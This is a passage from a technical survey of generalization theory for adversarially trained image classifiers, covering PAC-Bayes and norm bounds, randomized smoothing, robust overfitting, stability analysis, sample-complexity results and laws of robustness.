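Their argument covers bounds on the difference between training and test error in both directions, so it doesn't rule out a bound that limits only how far test error exceeds training error. They show, however, that existing PAC-Bayes bounds don't avoid the argument this way. The argument also doesn't rule out successful bounds for networks trained with explicit regularization such as weight decay, which most of the adversarially trained VGG networks used.

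### The same classifier under attack

Nagarajan and Kolter did not consider adversaries, but the formula for linear classifiers gives the effect of an attack on their example. The weight vector has length $6\sqrt n$, so an $\ell_2$ attack of radius $3/\sqrt n$ lowers every margin by 18. Training margins fall from 36 to 18, and margins on new examples fall from 4 to −14. The robust error is therefore 0% in training and almost 100% in testing, although the gap between clean training and test error is almost zero. With 10,000 examples, this attack changes an input by about 0.5% of its length.

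The standard norm bound for linear classifiers, with $\gamma$ set to the typical training margin in each case, gives about 1.9 for the clean gap and 3.8 for the robust gap. Both exceed 1, so they are vacuous. The robust gap is close to 1, so its bound is about 4 times too large, whereas the clean gap is close to 0. The memorized noise rarely affects a new input by chance, but it gives an adversary a direction to exploit. If deep networks behave similarly, large norms reflect a real weakness under attack, and the harder problem for norm bounds is explaining why the clean gap is so small.

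### Bounds below 1 for randomized networks

Useful guarantees for networks under attack do exist, but for a different kind of classifier. Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2023), in *Non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for Models under Adversarial Corruptions*, obtained bounds below 1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for $\ell_2$ attacks. Their method has four parts:

1. The classifier draws its weights at random from a Gaussian distribution $Q$ centred on the trained weights.
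2. For given weights, it adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$ to the image many times and outputs the most frequent class. This is randomized smoothing. If one class appears with probability $p>1/2$, no perturbation shorter than $s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can change the output, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. With $s=0.5$ and $p=0.95$, this guaranteed radius is 0.82.
3. A training image counts as an error if the output is wrong or the guaranteed radius is smaller than the attack's. This needs no search for the worst perturbation.
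4. A PAC-Bayes inequality turns the training error rate $\hat q$ into a bound on the robust error rate for new images, the largest $q$ that satisfies

$$\hat q\ln\frac{\hat q}{q}+(1-\hat q)\ln\frac{1-\hat q}{1-q}\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}.$$

For example, with 50,000 images, a training error rate of 30% and a divergence of 2,500, the bound is about 45%. In practice, the calculation also allows for sampling error in the first two parts.

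The new method measures the error of the noisy network directly, so it can use as much weight noise as the network tolerates, and its bound contains no product of spectral norms. In the ordinary PAC-Bayes proof, the norms determine how much noise is safe in the worst case. For the three-layer MNIST network discussed earlier, the proof of Xiao and colleagues allows noise with a standard deviation of about $2\times10^{-6}$ per weight, roughly a ten-thousandth of a typical weight in the first layer. The new method also minimizes an approximation of its bound during training. On CIFAR-10, the difference between its bound and the training error hardly changed when the network grew from 4.8 million to 41 million parameters.

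The guarantee applies to the average over random weights, not to one ordinary trained network, and every prediction requires many noisy copies of the image. Like the surrogate bounds of 2018, the result bounds robust test error from above but does not bound the robust generalization gap, because the training term counts some images as errors even though no attack could change their classification. It therefore doesn't explain the gap of a PGD-trained network.

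Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2024) prove in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks* that adding noise to a linear classifier's weights raises its expected worst-case loss. This happens because an $\ell_2$ adversary lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, and noise makes the weight vector longer on average. They expect input smoothing to offset this, since it limits how fast predictions can change with the input, regardless of the weights.

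Other informative bounds weaken the attack or simplify the model. *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) obtains bounds below 1 for risk averaged over perturbations rather than worst-case risk. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) derives guarantees for linear regression with a distribution over its weights.

### Test error that rises during training

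A norm bound applies to a given set of weights, however training reached them, so it can't predict when training should stop. The stopping point matters a great deal for robustness. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that robust test error often rises late in adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, it fell to about 43% shortly after the first reduction of the learning rate, then rose to about 51% by the end. This robust overfitting also appeared on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and under both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks.

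Early stopping matched the gains of almost all the newer training methods of the time. Rice and colleagues also tried regularization, data augmentation and other remedies, but none by itself did significantly better than early stopping. They found that double descent, in which test error rises and then falls again as networks get larger, occurs under adversarial training but does not explain the overfitting.

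Norm bounds are compatible with these results, because weights can grow relative to margins as training continues, but the theorems don't imply that they do. The limited success of regularization also suggests that penalizing the norms is not enough to prevent overfitting, although a penalty on the weights does not control their size relative to the margins.

### Stability and the jumping attack

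Stability analysis gives bounds that depend on training time. It measures how far the final weights move if one training example changes. If they move little, the network can't depend strongly on any single example, so its training and test losses must be close.

Suppose training takes $t$ steps of size $\eta$ on a convex loss, and the loss changes by at most $g$ per unit of change in the weights. Compare two runs that differ in one of $n$ examples. Without an attack, a step on a shared example never moves the two sets of weights further apart if the loss is smooth and the steps are small. A step on the changed example can separate them by up to $2\eta g$, but this example comes up once in $n$ steps on average. After $t$ steps the expected separation is at most $2\eta tg/n$, and the expected generalization gap is at most $g$ times that.

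With an adversary, two training runs can diverge even on the examples they share, because a small change in the weights can abruptly change the worst perturbation. In the one-weight model, the slope of the worst score in $w$ is $x-\varepsilon$ for positive $w$ and $x+\varepsilon$ for negative $w$, so two runs with nearly equal weights on opposite sides of zero can receive updates that differ by $2\varepsilon\eta$. Xiao and other co-authors analysed this effect for a single learner in 2022. In the 2026 journal paper, Xiao and colleagues name the non-smooth worst-case loss as a possible cause of poor robust generalization.

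Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, extended the analysis to several learners that hold separate data and repeatedly average their weights with their neighbours. For a constant step size and $n$ examples in total, they prove

$$|\text{expected robust gap}|\le2g\eta t\Big(c\,\varepsilon+\frac gn\Big),$$

where $c$ limits how fast the weight gradient changes with the input. With one learner, this becomes the earlier result. They also assume that each worst perturbation is unique, so that the worst-case loss is differentiable.

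The term with $\varepsilon$ grows with training time and does not shrink with more data. For example, with $g=c=1$, $\eta t=3$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound is 0.66 for 100 examples and 0.60 for 10,000. Without the attack, it would fall from 0.06 to 0.0006.

This floor is at least partly an artefact of the method. For logistic regression, the two theories complement each other, because training time limits the norm used in the norm bound. The weights can't move further than $g\eta t$ from their starting point. If they start at zero, their length is at most 3 in the example, and the linear norm bound limits the expected gap to $6/\sqrt n$ when perturbed inputs have length at most 1. With 10,000 examples this is 0.06, a tenth of the stability bound.

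Hosseini and colleagues also combine their bound with the error left by incomplete optimization, which falls in proportion to $1/(\eta t)$. Ignoring constants and a smaller term, the best value of $\eta t$ is $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon+1/n}$. With 10,000 examples, that value is 100 without an attack and about 3.2 with $\varepsilon=0.1$, which supports stopping training much earlier under attack.

An experiment tested the predictions with ten learners, each with ten artificial examples in 200 dimensions. The gap grew with both the radius and the number of steps. It was smaller when all learners could communicate than when they were isolated, a difference the bound doesn't capture. The experiment used logistic regression, so it does not establish that the same mechanism causes overfitting in deep networks.

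### Why robust learning can need more data

Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that robust learning can require far more examples than ordinary learning, even for two Gaussian classes. Each example $x$ with label $y=\pm1$ is $y\theta$ plus independent noise in every coordinate, where $\theta$ has length $\sqrt d$ and the noise has a standard deviation of order $d^{1/4}$. One example is enough to learn a classifier with a small clean error. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of size $\varepsilon$, averaging the examples works with $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ of them, and no learning algorithm can succeed with fewer than $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\ln d$, both up to constants.

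The formula for the linear worst case shows where $\sqrt d$ comes from. The average of $y_ix_i$, which we call $w$, equals $\theta$ plus averaged noise. On a new example, the noise in $w$ mostly cancels because its products with the fresh noise have random signs. The adversary's damage, $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, adds the absolute values of the coordinates of $w$, so the noise does not cancel.

Suppose $d=10{,}000$, every entry of $\theta$ is $\pm1$, the noise has standard deviation 6.5 and $\varepsilon=0.5$. The approximate results are:

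| Training examples | Average absolute weight | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 1% | Nearly 100% |
| 10 | 1.8 | Near 0% | 28% |
| 25 | 1.3 | Near 0% | 0.1% |

The signal contributes 1 to the margin per coordinate, and the attack removes $\varepsilon$ times the average absolute weight. With one training example, the attack removes 2.6. More data reduces the noise in the weights until the signal contributes more than the attack removes.

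This result gives a reason for large norms, which the bounds do not. In this model the weights are large relative to the signal because there are too few examples to average out the noise. The theorem is also stronger than a norm bound in one respect, because it applies to every learning algorithm. A regularizer can't make up for the missing information unless it adds correct assumptions about the data.

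The gains from synthetic images on CIFAR-10 also suggest that robust learning needs more data, though those images carry information from the model that generated them. But for VGG networks on CIFAR-100, five times as many real images barely reduced the robust gap. This could be because 50,000 images are still too few, but the Gaussian theorem gives no sample size for photographs.

### The slope that robust fitting requires

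Another possible explanation is that a network with small weights cannot fit the perturbed training data. Xiao and colleagues propose this as a hypothesis and say that testing it properly would require larger experiments.

A simple calculation shows that some increase is unavoidable. Suppose two training images with different labels are a distance $D$ apart, and a two-class network must give one a score of at least $\gamma$ and the other at most $-\gamma$. The score has to change by $2\gamma$ over the distance $D$. If both images must keep these scores under any perturbation of size $\varepsilon$, only the distance $D-2\varepsilon$ remains for the change. The network's steepest slope $\tau$ must therefore satisfy

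$$\frac\tau\gamma\ge\frac2{D-2\varepsilon}.$$

If the closest such images differed by 0.2 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, an attack of radius 8/255 would raise the required slope by 46%. The slope in the $\ell_2$ norm is at most the product of spectral norms, so fitting steeper slopes can also require a larger product. But the PAC-Bayes bound on CIFAR-10 increased 45-fold under adversarial training. Fitting the attacked images might require a far larger increase than this calculation implies, or training might produce larger weights than necessary.

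### The law of robustness

Laws of robustness are theorems that give lower limits on the slope of a function that fits noisy labels. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) recounts a result by Bubeck and Sellke, who proved that, for a broad class of data distributions, fitting $n$ noisy examples in $d$ dimensions with a bounded slope requires on the order of $nd$ parameters. With $p$ parameters, the slope must be at least of order $\sqrt{nd/p}$. For CIFAR-10, $nd$ is about 154 million, so a network with 20 million parameters would need a slope of at least about 2.8, ignoring constant factors.

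This gives another reason for large norms, but it also applies to fitting clean images, so it can't by itself explain why adversarial training produces larger norms than ordinary training.

More and colleagues connect these laws to the robust generalization gap through Rademacher complexity. They use squared loss and labels between −1 and 1. Let $\nu^2$ be the part of the label variance that no function of the input can predict, and let $\hat R_0$ be the clean training loss. A perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ changes the output by at most $\tau\varepsilon$, so the robust training loss is at most $(\sqrt{\hat R_0}+\tau\varepsilon)^2$. The robust test loss is at least $\nu^2$. Subtracting gives

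$$\text{robust gap}\ge\nu^2-\big(\sqrt{\hat R_0}+\tau\varepsilon\big)^2.$$

For example, a function that fits noisy labels perfectly with $\nu^2=0.25$ and $\tau\varepsilon=0.2$ has a gap of at least 0.21. By the standard generalization theorem, a gap of this size requires a class whose worst-case losses have a Rademacher complexity of about 0.1 or more. This complexity is provably at most eight times that of the class of all bounded functions with slope at most $\tau$. The complexity of the latter class shrinks as the sample size $n$ grows unless $\tau$ also grows, which leads to a lower limit on $\tau$ of order $n^{1/d}$. An earlier law for arbitrary data distributions gives the same order.

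For images, this order is nearly constant, like Chu's factor $n^{-1/d}$. When More and colleagues consider only functions with small loss, the limit also depends on the perturbation radius and the sample size.

Unexpectedly, for a given clean training loss, the inequality guarantees the largest robust gap when the function is smoothest, because a smooth function also fits the perturbed training data well. A small slope therefore doesn't ensure a small robust gap if the function has memorized noise. The guarantee disappears when labels contain no noise, so it can't explain the gap on data whose labels are almost all correct.

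### When the network is too small

Results on expressive power concern the size of the network rather than its weights. Li, Jin and colleagues proved in 2022 that a moderately large ReLU network can fit perturbed training data. They also proved that some well-separated data distributions leave a constant robust generalization gap unless the network's size is exponential in the input dimension, even when a linear classifier separates the clean data. Robustness on new data requires correct predictions around every point that the distribution can produce, not only around the $n$ training points.

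If the data lie on a $k$-dimensional surface, a network of size exponential in $k$ is enough, and in the worst case the size must be exponential in $k$. For real images, $k$ may be far smaller than the number of pixels.

This explanation competes with the one based on norms. On such a distribution, a network that is too small has a high robust test error whatever its norms are, so shrinking the weights can reduce the gap only by raising the training error. However, the theorem holds for the hardest distributions and does not establish that CIFAR-10 is one of them.
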